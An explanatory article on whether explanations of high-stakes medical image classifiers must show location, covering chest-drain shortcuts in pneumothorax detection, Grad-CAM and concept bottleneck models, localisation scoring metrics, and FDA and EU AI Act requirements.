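# Spatial requirements for explanations in high-stakes image classification

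## How image classifiers are explained by regions and by concepts

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed list, such as "fracture" and "no fracture". The calculation is too long to follow by eye, so researchers have developed two main ways of explaining its result. A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each location in the image by its importance to the model's output, but does not name what is there. Viewers usually see it as a colour overlay on the image. A concept explanation lists how strongly the model scored properties that people can name, such as "irregular border" for a skin lesion. Most concept explanations do not show where in the image those properties appear.

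Explanations matter most in high-stakes classification, where a wrong decision causes serious harm and a person checks the output. That person wants to know whether a score is based on the disease or on something that tends to accompany it. In a well-measured example from radiology, the score for a collapsed lung is based on the tube that doctors use to treat it.

### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. According to *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features*, the American College of Radiology counts it among the findings that clinicians should hear about within minutes. The sign on an X-ray can be a thin, faint "pleural line" where the edge of the lung has pulled away from the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, which is much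 easier to spot than the line. X-rays often wait in a long queue for a radiologist. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) trained networks on 13,292 images, aiming to move likely cases to the front, though a case that such a system misses stays in the queue.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) documented the drain problem. The team took an existing network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and had a radiologist review its mistakes. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether a drain was present, and the team recomputed the AUC for each group. The AUC is the probability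 that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictive value, the share of its positive calls that were correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. By their count, 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so those patients were already being treated. The network performed poorly on the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the reading, and the overall AUC did not show this.

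Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern in a different collection, CheXpert. Their classifier's AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, 0.77 when none had, and 0.81 for an even mix. The even mix falls halfway because, if the disease-free images stay the same, the overall AUC is the average of the subgroup AUCs, weighted by each subgroup's share of the positive cases. Applied to the CXR14 figures, this gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, somewhat above the 0.87 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report. Perhaps the true share of drains was lower than 80%, or the two subgroups were compared with different disease-free images. Annotators differ on how common drains are in CXR14.

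A gap in AUC does not by itself prove that the network uses the tube. Doctors might drain the larger collapses, which would be easier to see anyway. Three findings count against that reading:

- Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that their model's confidence in pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, and that this held for patients without a pneumothorax too. An easily visible collapse cannot raise the score where there is no collapse.
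- Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, looked only at the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. They left eight large pretrained networks unchanged and trained a single final layer on top of each. One of them, MedImageInsights, caught 96.7% of the small cases with a tube. Without a tube, none of the eight did better than guessing.
- In the same data, tubes were slightly more common among the smallest pneumothoraces (77%) than among the largest (71%), so size and treatment did not go together in the way the objection needs.

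The drain is therefore a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data without being evidence for it. How much a network relies on it depends on the training data. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set in which 75% of pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the others had none. Their network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and the others did not. When this pattern was reversed, the AUC fell to 0.226, far below guessing, because the network usually ranked patients with a drain and no pneumothorax above patients with a pneumothorax and no drain. The AUC of MedSigLIP, a recent medical foundation model, fell from 0.893 to 0.568 in the same comparison. The test set held only 100 images and the training set was built to contain the shortcut, so these results show how severe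 the problem can be but are weak evidence about the typical case.

Subgroup figures can also look better than they should. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for the model MedCLIP. A model could rely heavily on drains and still show such a small gap, because the team also divided the disease-free images by drain status. Within each group, either every image has a drain or none does, so the drain cannot help or hurt the ranking. The drain labels were also unreliable, since three of the five images the team inspected had a drain but were labelled "no drain".

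### From pixels to feature maps

For each class $t$, a classifier computes a number $y^t$, the logit, which can take any value. A fixed function converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 1.8 becomes 0.86. The score applies to the whole image, as do the labels in ordinary training ("pneumothorax", yes or no), so training does not penalise a network for basing a "yes" on the chest tube.

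An image classifier has many layers between the pixels and the logit. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, and each map records how strongly the layer responds to one learned pattern at each position. The grids usually get coarser and more numerous with depth. Ark+, one of the networks that Li and colleagues tested, turns an X-ray of 768 × 768 pixels into 192 maps of 192 × 192 cells, then 384 maps of 96 × 96, then 768 of 48 × 48, and finally 1,536 of 24 × 24. Each cell in the final maps lines up with a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in the X-ray.

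It is tempting to read that cell as a summary of its patch, and this is a mistake. The part of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field, and in a deep layer the receptive field is far larger than the patch. In a convolutional network, a cell in the first layer might depend on a 3 × 3 block of pixels. A cell in the next layer depends on a 3 × 3 block of first-layer cells, each with its own 3 × 3 block of pixels, which makes 5 × 5 pixels in all. In general, if layer $l$ uses filters $k_l$ cells wide and neighbouring cells in the layer below are $j_{l-1}$ pixels apart, the width of the receptive field grows as

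$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}$$

Every time the network halves its grid, the spacing $j$ doubles, and each later layer adds twice as much as before.

For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this sum comes to more than 400 pixels at the last stage, where cells are 32 pixels apart. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) applied that network to brain scans of 384 × 384 pixels, which makes the last grid 12 × 12. A cell near the middle of that grid can depend on every pixel in the scan, although its position corresponds to only 1/144 of the image. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually affect the cell more, but this is not guaranteed. Transformers, the other common design, use an operation called attention to exchange information directly between distant patches,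 so their cells can also draw on the whole image.

In the chest X-ray, a strong response in the cell over the top of the lung may therefore come from a tube several centimetres away.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, a widely used method for making heatmaps, works on the feature maps of one chosen layer, usually the last. Write $F^k_{p,q}$ for the value of the $k$-th feature map at row $p$ and column $q$, on a grid of $H \times W$ cells. In the form that Akter and colleagues give, with slightly different letters, the method first computes one weight per feature map:

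$$\alpha_k^t = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p=1}^{H}\sum_{q=1}^{W}\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial F^k_{p,q}}$$

The fraction inside the sums is a gradient: how much the logit for class $t$ would rise for a tiny rise in that one cell. Averaging over all the cells gives a single number for how much the class depends on that feature map. The heatmap is then

$$M^t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^t F^k\Big)$$

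The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the image.

In an invented example, a layer has two feature maps. The first has the value 4 in the cell over the drain, the second has the value 3 in the cell over the edge of the lung, and each is 0 everywhere else. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.2, the heatmap shows 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 at the drain and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 at the lung edge, so the drain appears four times as strong. If the second weight were −0.2, the value at the lung edge would be −0.6 and ReLU would set it to 0, so the heatmap does not show evidence against the class.

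Because each feature map's weight is averaged over the grid, a cell can be highlighted even where its own gradient is zero, if the same feature map matters elsewhere. The calculation also stops at the chosen layer, so it identifies cells with a large weighted signal but does not trace that signal back to the pixels that produced it, which may lie anywhere in the receptive field.

### Concept bottleneck models and concept vectors

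A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the explanation built into its structure. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, describe it as two functions applied in turn:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The concept predictor $g$ takes the image $x$ and returns a list of concept scores $\hat{c}$, each between 0 and 1. The label predictor $f$ takes only those scores and returns the class. Usually $f$ is simple, often a single weighted sum, so a person can trace a wrong label back to the concept score that caused it.

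A CBM for the chest X-ray might use two concepts, "pleural line visible" and "no lung markings beyond the line". Suppose $f$ computes the logit as 3 times the first score plus 2 times the second, minus 2.5 (the numbers are again invented). Concept scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a logit of 2.7 + 1.6 − 2.5 = 1.8, which corresponds to a pneumothorax score of 0.86. A radiologist who sees no pleural line can change the 0.9 to 0.1, and the pneumothorax score drops to 0.35. The step from concepts to pneumothorax score can therefore be inspected, but the concept predictor $g$ is an ordinary deep network, with the same wide receptive fields as any other. The standard concept labels record only that a concept is present somewhere in the image.

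A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a trained network's internal features, fitted to separate examples of a concept from other images. An analyst can measure how the class score changes along that direction to estimate whether the concept raises or lowers the score, without retraining the network.

### Place, use and name

Suppose the chest X-ray classifier returns 0.9 for pneumothorax, and the heatmap highlights the upper left lung, where a radiologist agrees that air has collected. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks convincing to a person. This depends on the viewer's judgment, so a heatmap can be plausible regardless of how the network computed its score.

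Localisation is the agreement between a heatmap and the reference region, the area that experts have marked as containing the finding. It can be scored in several ways, and the map in the example would score well. Chest drains make localisation harder to check, because the tube often ends inside the pocket of air it drains, and a single cell 32 pixels wide can cover both the tube and the edge of the lung.

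A map can highlight the correct place even if the model didn't use it. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the output depends on, and testing it requires altering the image, for instance by hiding a region and measuring the change in the score. If the score stays at 0.9 with the air pocket hidden and falls to 0.3 with the tube hidden, a map that highlights the air pocket is well placed but unfaithful. A map that highlights the tube would score badly on localisation, but it would be faithful and far more useful to the radiologist, because it would expose the model's use of the tube as a shortcut.

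Localisation and faithfulness can also diverge in practice. Akter and colleagues added a training objective that keeps heatmaps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of heatmaps whose brightest point fell inside the brain tumour rose from 27% to 36%. On three faithfulness tests, which hide or restore parts of the image, one score improved, one worsened and one did not change. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so it gives little support for any claim about the training method, but it is enough to show that better localisation need not bring better faithfulness.

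Unlike a heatmap, a concept explanation names what the model detected, and that name can be wrong. A CBM trained on images that often contain drains could give "pleural line visible" a score of 0.9 because there is a drain in the image. The explanation would then be false even though the step from concepts to class is transparent. Raman and colleagues describe the same fault in a "Red Fruit" score that depends on the fruit bowl, and they test for it by changing the image outside the concept's region.

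A CAV can correctly represent a named concept that has little effect on the network's output. When Kina and Petersen rescaled their network's scores separately for images with and without a drain, its AUC on images that had the drain or the disease but not both rose from 0.226 to 0.73. The network itself had not changed, so its features had carried information about the lung all along, even though its original output mostly followed the drain. An analyst might well have found a direction for "pleural line visible" in that network, but a radiologist who took it as the reason for the score would have been misled.

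## Deciding whether an explanation has to show location

Whether an explanation has to show a location depends on what its reader will do next. A doctor about to put a needle into a lung needs to know where the suspicious tissue is. Software that moves an X-ray up a queue can leave the location out, because a radiologist will read the whole image anyway. An assessor should therefore establish how the explanation will be used before comparing heatmaps with concept scores.

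### Four questions about use

If the answer to more than one of these questions is yes, all of the matching requirements apply.

1. Will someone act at a particular site because of the output, for instance by taking a biopsy or cutting out tissue? Then the location is part of the output, and the developer has to measure how often it is wrong. A heatmap that explains a classifier is not enough.
2. Will someone check the finding against the image before accepting it? Then the explanation has to show what that check requires. For a local finding this is a place. For a measurement it is the lines that the software measured, and for a disease spread through an organ it is a named pattern with a rough distribution.
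3. Is someone looking for shortcuts? That person needs a faithful map of the whole image, including the corners with no anatomy in them. The map doesn't have to agree with the reference region.
4. Will the output only change the order of a worklist? Then the reader needs no location, but the hospital needs accuracy figures for the patients who would suffer most from waiting.

The answer to the third question is usually yes for worklist software as well, at least during development. If the software wrongly ranks patients who already have a chest drain above untreated ones, a developer can discover this with heatmaps that clinicians never see.

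The precision required also depends on how the explanation will be used. Suppose the target is round with radius $r$, and the centre of the mark is a distance $d$ from the target's centre. A needle aimed at the centre of the mark hits the target only if $d < r$, which for a nodule 10 mm across means an error below 5 mm. A radiologist who only has to look in the right area can tolerate an error of a few centimetres, so a mark that is far too imprecise for a biopsy can still be good enough for checking.

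### Six cases

A lung nodule is a small round spot that may be an early cancer, and a rib can hide it on an X-ray. If software outputs only "nodule, 0.9", the radiologist has to search both lungs. A radiologist who finds nothing can't tell whether the software was wrong or the nodule is hard to see, so checking the output requires a location. According to the regulatory record republished by Innolitics, Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection marks the location of suspected nodules of 10 to 30 mm on chest X-rays and serves as a second reader.

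A heatmap could show a doctor where to look, but it would be too coarse to guide a biopsy needle. If an X-ray covers 43 cm and the network's last grid is 24 cells across, as in Ark+, each cell is about 18 mm wide. Even when the map highlights the correct cell, the centre of that cell can be almost 13 mm from the centre of the nodule. In practice, doctors would normally order a CT scan before a biopsy and use it to target the needle.

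An enlarged heart is a matter of proportion. Radiologists divide the greatest width of the heart by the greatest inner width of the chest:

$$\text{CTR} = \frac{W_{\text{heart}}}{W_{\text{chest}}}$$

On a standard frontal X-ray, an adult's heart is conventionally considered enlarged if the cardiothoracic ratio (CTR) is above 0.5. If the software measures the heart as 15.4 cm wide and the chest as 28 cm wide, the ratio is 0.55. A heatmap would probably cover the heart, which every reader can already locate. If the software had placed one edge of the heart 1.5 cm too far out, the true ratio would be 13.9 / 28 = 0.496 and the heart would not count as enlarged, but the heatmap could look the same. Two lines drawn on the image, labelled with their lengths, would let the reader see the mistake immediately. If the software gives only a score, the reader can still check it by measuring the two widths,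 so a missing location does less harm here than with a nodule.

Pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, often affects large parts of both, so an accurate heatmap would cover much of the lungs, as it would for a widespread infection. The reader needs the name of the pattern, such as "reticulation" (a net of fine lines) or "honeycombing" (clusters of small cysts), which concept scores can supply. Distribution still matters, because the most common form of fibrosis is usually worst at the bases and outer edges of the lungs, while some other scarring diseases tend to be worse at the top. A concept score for each of six zones, three per lung, would convey this better than a single score or a fine-grained map. A heatmap with one small bright spot should raise suspicion in a patient with widespread fibrosis, because the classifier may have relied on one patch of scarring or on something else.

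The location of a skin lesion is often known before the software runs. Dermatologists take a magnified photograph with one lesion in the middle, and if they remove the whole lesion they need no further guidance about the site. A score for "irregular border" is then more useful to them than a coloured blob over the lesion. They need location when they sample only part of a large lesion, since a sample from the wrong part can miss a melanoma, and when the photograph shows a whole back with dozens of moles. A map can also help show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as ink outside the lesion. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, found that ink drawn on the skin next to harmless moles raised a classifier's melanoma scores.

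BriefCase, a product that flags suspected pneumothorax, is used only to order the radiologist's worklist. *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists its results on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of them positive: a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 90.8%, an AUC of 0.969 and a time to notification of 13.1 seconds. None of these results concerns location. Suppose 2% of the X-rays in a queue of 1,000 show a pneumothorax. At those rates, the software would flag about 19 of the 20 true cases and about 90 of the other 980, so only about one flag in six would be correct. This is tolerable if a false flag only changes the reading order, but it would be much less so if each flag came with a coloured region that could lead the radiologist to see a collapse there. A more pressing gap than the missing location measure is that the chapter lists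 no separate figures for patients without a drain.

Airport security offers an example outside medicine. In 2011 the US Transportation Security Administration began to install software on its body scanners that replaced each passenger's image with a generic outline of a person. If the software detects something, it marks the area on the outline and an officer searches the passenger there; otherwise the screen shows "OK". The officer needs to know where to search, so a score of "threat, 0.9" alone would be of little use. Because the scanner no longer displays the passenger's image, the officer can check a mark only by physical search. A missed object doesn't lead to a search, so the error rate of the marks has to come from testing before deployment.

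### A detector's marks and a classifier's heatmap

Samsung's nodule marks and the airport software's boxes come from detectors. To train a typical detector, experts draw a box or an outline around every finding, and the training penalises the network for each finding it misses and each mark it puts in the wrong place. The developer then chooses a score above which a mark appears and counts the errors. Suppose 100 X-rays contain 120 nodules, and the detector marks 96 of them plus 30 other spots. Its sensitivity per nodule is 0.80, and it makes 0.3 false marks per image. (The count needs a rule for when a mark is close enough to be a hit.)

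A heatmap such as Grad-CAM has no error rate of this kind unless someone measures one, because the classifier it explains was trained only on labels for whole images. A heatmap and a detector's mark can look almost identical on screen, and a reader who confuses them can make several kinds of mistake.

The first problem is that a heatmap cannot reliably show that there is nothing to find. Software usually divides each map by its own highest value before colouring it. In the Grad-CAM example above, the values were 2.4 at the drain and 0.6 at the edge of the lung, which become 1 and 0.25. In a healthy patient, the same two cells might have values of 0.04 and 0.01, which also become 1 and 0.25. The two patients therefore get the same picture, even if the healthy patient's pneumothorax score is close to zero.

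Blank areas on a map can also mislead. A classifier that only detects whether an image contains any nodules can give a high score because of one nodule, and its map may leave a second one blank. A reader who believes the software has marked every nodule would take the blank area as clear. A detector can also miss the second nodule, but its measured sensitivity indicates how often to expect this.

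Vendors may also quote a classifier's accuracy next to its heatmap, as if it applied to the highlighted region. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of patients with a disease, and its map is brightest in the right place for 60% of those it catches. Then 0.94 × 0.60 = 56% of patients with the disease get both a correct label and a correct location. If the classifier predicts a collapsed lung because it recognizes a chest drain, a faithful map highlights the drain, and a reader who expects the map to locate the disease would mistake the drain's position for that of the collapsed lung.

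A detector's mark gives the predicted location of a finding, and it is a mistake to read it as an explanation of the prediction. The detector may have used tissue well outside the box, since its features have wide receptive fields like any other network's. Some products also use one network for the score and another for the marks, in which case the marks may have no bearing on how the score was produced. Detectors therefore need faithfulness tests as much as classifiers do if anyone wants to know what their output depends on.

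### What US device rules allow on the screen

How the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software depends partly on whether it shows the clinician a location. The table summarises four device types in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, based on the eCFR text of *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* current to 13 August 2026.

| Section | Device type | Location shown to the user | What testing has to demonstrate |
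|---|---|---|---|
| § 892.2060 | Diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer | Not part of the definition; the software characterises lesions already identified on the image | Readers perform better with it |
| § 892.2070 | Medical image analyser | Yes, this is its purpose | Readers perform better with it |
| § 892.2080 | Triage and notification software | No, by definition | Triage is effective, for example through a shorter time to review |
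| § 892.2090 | Detection and diagnosis software | Yes, along with the presence and character of the finding | Readers perform better with it; if it outputs a location, the location is accurate |

A neighbouring section, § 892.2055, dates from June 2026 and suits the case of an enlarged heart. It covers machine-learning software that makes measurements on images and has a pre-agreed plan for later changes to the software. Its functions include outlining structures and placing landmarks.

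All of these types are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Developers normally have to notify the FDA before marketing a product of the four types in the table. A petition asked the FDA to exempt these four from this step under certain conditions, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. Its reasons included variable performance and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026).

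The FDA applied these distinctions to three examples in its order on medical image analysers (Federal Register, 2020). Software that marks regions of interest likely belongs under § 892.2070 if it covers one of the listed uses. Software that reports a measure of disease risk likely belongs under § 892.2060, and software that suggests a reading order likely belongs under § 892.2080.

The triage definition is unusually explicit that software in this class may not "mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location" on the image. In *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), FDA identified one risk as clinicians using triage output for diagnosis. FDA's *Product Classification* entry for the same software also excludes any information from the image analysis beyond the triage and the notification. Developers have designed products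 to fit these limits. An abdominal CT product, described in a record that Innolitics republishes, sends a notification with compressed, unannotated preview images and is not for diagnostic use. A mammography product, also listed by Innolitics, analyses suspicious regions internally but flags only the exam.

None of the four definitions mentions heatmaps, so the following is inferred from their wording, and the FDA could decide differently about a particular product. Triage software that overlays a heatmap on the X-ray would seem to fall outside § 892.2080, because the overlay highlights a location. Showing the heatmap in a separate window probably wouldn't change this, given the exclusion in the product classification. Calling it an "explanation" probably wouldn't either, since § 892.2070 covers software intended to direct attention to parts of an image "in any other manner". Under § 892.2090,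 a heatmap that a clinician would read as the position of a fracture seems to be a localisation output, and the developer would then have to test its accuracy. The definitions concern what the device does for its users, so a developer should be free to use heatmaps before release to check whether the model relies on shortcuts.

### What European law requires

Two duties in the EU's AI Act bear on explanations, and neither mentions location. The first requires transparency towards "deployers", the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. A heatmap, concept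 scores or a clear account of when the system fails could each help to meet this duty. Still, it would be hard to argue that a surgeon can use a nodule score appropriately without knowing which spot it refers to. In that case, the duty may in effect require showing location, though that too is an inference.

The second duty is to explain decisions to the people they affect. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people can ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Annex III deals with areas such as employment and law enforcement, whereas most diagnostic imaging software is high-risk as a medical device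 under Annex I, so a patient with a misread X-ray would usually have no claim under Article 86. Annex III does list triage of emergency patients, and lawyers could argue about whether that includes a worklist tool in an emergency department.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among the systems with the later date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital may therefore be using software in 2029 that is exempt from Article 13.

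Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear, because the amendment did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The position of medical devices could also change again, because a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make medical device law the primary framework for them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

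### The case for validation over explanation

Some critics think the emphasis on explanation is misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs helped patients justified their use. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting treatments that had a convincing theory but no good trials behind them. London concluded that insisting on explanation could harm patients if a less explainable system is more accurate and researchers have verified its accuracy for a specific task.

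*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) criticizes heatmaps and similar methods. The region a heatmap highlights on a chest X-ray can contain a cloudy patch of lung, the border of the heart and perhaps a faint texture from the scanner. The map does not show which of these affected the score, and doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have used themselves. Such an explanation can raise a doctor's confidence in a wrong output. The paper recommends thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, and describes explanations as useful mainly for developing and auditing models.

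One reply is that validation data can contain the same shortcut as training data. Testing the pneumothorax network on data from another hospital might not have exposed the problem, since patients there have chest drains too. Defenders of validation can answer that Oakden-Rayner's team did find the weakness through better validation, using the network's errors and subgroup results rather than a heatmap. This is a strong answer, but it depends on somebody suspecting the drain, because a test set can be split only by factors that people have thought of. A faithful map can suggest more factors. This suggests using maps to decide what to test and subgroup accuracy to settle it, which is close to the role that Ghassemi and colleagues left open for maps.

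The comparison with drugs has a weak point too, because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, whereas an image classifier has to work with new scanners, patients and treatment habits. London's argument also relies on strong evidence of benefit, which imaging software often lacks. RSNA, a society of radiologists, wrote in its comments on the US exemption petition that prospective trials remain relatively scarce and that most imaging models have been trained only on retrospective data. By London's standard, many products would need better evidence with or without an explanation.

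Another reply is that a doctor who knows the software is right 94% of the time still can't tell whether it is right about a particular patient. A mark on a suspected nodule helps because the doctor can look at that spot and disagree. A heatmap over a plainly diseased lung may not help, for the reason Ghassemi and colleagues gave. Reader studies can test whether doctors catch more errors when explanations show location. Some researchers accept the criticism of heatmaps but blame the practice of explaining a model after it is trained, and prefer models that are interpretable by design.

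The disagreement matters little when someone has to act at a specific site. A clinician doing a biopsy needs to know where to put the needle, so the location is one of the outputs whose accuracy London and Ghassemi's group would want verified. A high AUC for the whole image does not show that the location is accurate.

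## Measuring whether a heatmap falls on the right region

If an explanation has to show location, an assessor must measure how often the location is right, using images on which experts have drawn reference regions. The assessor should first check how well the experts agree, then choose a scoring method, then write down the pass mark, and only then score the heatmaps, separately for each finding and patient group. If the pass mark is set last, the assessor can easily end up with one that the software already meets.

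### Reference regions and expert agreement

Radiologists often disagree about where a finding begins and ends, so a reference region drawn by one radiologist partly reflects personal habit. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had two radiologists draw the reference regions for ten findings on chest X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Scoring this second group against the reference regions shows how well radiologists do on the same test as the software.

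The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. It can be surprisingly low even when two radiologists would probably think that they agreed. If their outlines cover 100 cells each and share 80, they cover 120 cells in total, so the IoU is 80 / 120 = 0.67. In the study's July 2022 preprint, the radiologists' best average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart, so they would have missed a pass mark of 0.75 on all ten findings. They did much better at marking a point inside the region, succeeding more than 90% of the time for four findings, including pneumothorax.

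The assessor also needs a rule for combining the experts' outlines. With three experts, the reference region could be the area that all three marked, the area that at least two marked, or the area that any of them marked. Requiring more experts to agree makes the region smaller and therefore harder for a heatmap to hit.

### Three scores for one map

The table shows an invented heatmap of 5 × 5 cells. The reference region, in bold, is an air pocket at the top of the lung. The high values in column 4 lie along a chest drain.

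| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **10** | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | **2** | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Let $M(u)$ denote the map's value at location $u$, and $R$ the reference region. The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest location, where $M(u)$ is highest, lies in $R$. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit. Here the brightest cell, A2, is in $R$, so the map scores a hit.

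To compute an IoU, the assessor first turns the map into a mark $B$ by keeping every cell above a cut-off:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap R|}{|B \cup R|}$$

With a cut-off at half the maximum, the mark consists of A2, C4, D4 and E4. It shares one cell with the region, and together they cover seven cells, so the IoU is 1/7 = 0.14.

Relevance mass accuracy needs no cut-off. It is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the region:

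$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} M(u)}{\sum_{u} M(u)}$$

The values inside the region add up to 18 and those outside to 22, so the mass accuracy is 18/40 = 0.45. The same map passes the pointing game but has a low IoU and a middling mass accuracy.

The IoU also depends heavily on the cut-off. At a fifth of the maximum, the mark includes all four cells of the region and the three drain cells, and the IoU rises to 4/7 = 0.57. A small change in the map can also worsen one score while improving the other. If A2 had the value 7, the brightest cells would lie on the drain and the pointing game would record a miss. But the IoU at half the maximum would double to 2/7 = 0.29, because the lower maximum would reduce the cut-off enough to include A3 in the mark.

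The best score depends on how the map will be used. Hit rate is best for a radiologist who wants to know where to look first. IoU suits software that draws an outline someone will measure or cut along. Relevance mass accuracy is useful when readers see the whole colour overlay, because it is the only one of the three that falls steadily as more of the colour lands outside the right region.

### How the FDA asks for marks to be scored

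Detectors raise the same scoring problem. The FDA's 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection covers software that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays and on CT scans of the lung or colon. It is not binding, and the agency did not write it for heatmaps, but most of it carries over. It lists five common criteria for comparing a mark with the reference region:

- whether the centre of the mark lies in the region
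- the distance between the centre of the mark and the centre of the region
- that distance divided by the region's greatest width
- the share of the mark's area that lies in the region
- the IoU of the mark and the region

With the cut-off at half its maximum, the invented heatmap has two separate marks, cell A2 and the strip along the drain. A2 lies wholly inside the region, so its centre is in the region and the share of its area inside is 1. Its IoU is 0.25, because it covers one of the region's four cells. A developer could present the same mark as excellent or poor by choice of criterion. The FDA asks developers to justify their criterion scientifically and to fix it before the evaluation starts. It also recommends reporting results at several cut-offs, which would show that A2 counts as a hit if the required IoU is 0.2 and as a miss if it is 0.3.

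The strip along the drain is a false mark, and the guidance calls for the average number of false marks per image, reported separately for healthy and ill patients. Research scores often leave out false marks. The pointing game is scored on the brightest point alone. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a network for locating chest X-ray findings, counts an expert's box as found if at least one predicted box overlaps it enough, so extra boxes don't lower that score.

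Developers should report how many experts defined the reference regions, their qualifications and instructions, what they knew about the patients, and how the developer resolved their disagreements. These experts should not also serve as readers in the study of how clinicians perform with the software, which FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers. The agency also suggests repeatedly drawing a new panel at random from the experts, rebuilding the reference regions and scoring the marks again each time. If the score varies widely between panels, it depends on which experts drew the outlines.

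### Baselines

A score means little until the assessor knows what a method with no information would get. If a lesion covers 4% of the image, a random point lands in it 4% of the time, a uniform heatmap has a relevance mass accuracy of 0.04, and marking the entire image gives an IoU of 0.04. For a heart that fills 25% of the image, all three baselines rise to 25%.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) builds this correction into its score, enrichment, which is the share of the map's value inside a region divided by the region's share of the image. A uniform map therefore always scores 1, and the invented heatmap scores 0.45 / 0.16 = 2.8.

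A fixed point can do much better than a random one, because organs sit in roughly the same place on most X-rays. For $N$ images with reference regions $R_i$, the best fixed point has a hit rate of

$$b = \max_u \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[u \in R_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the region covers $u$ and 0 if it doesn't. The assessor should choose the point on one set of images and score it on another.

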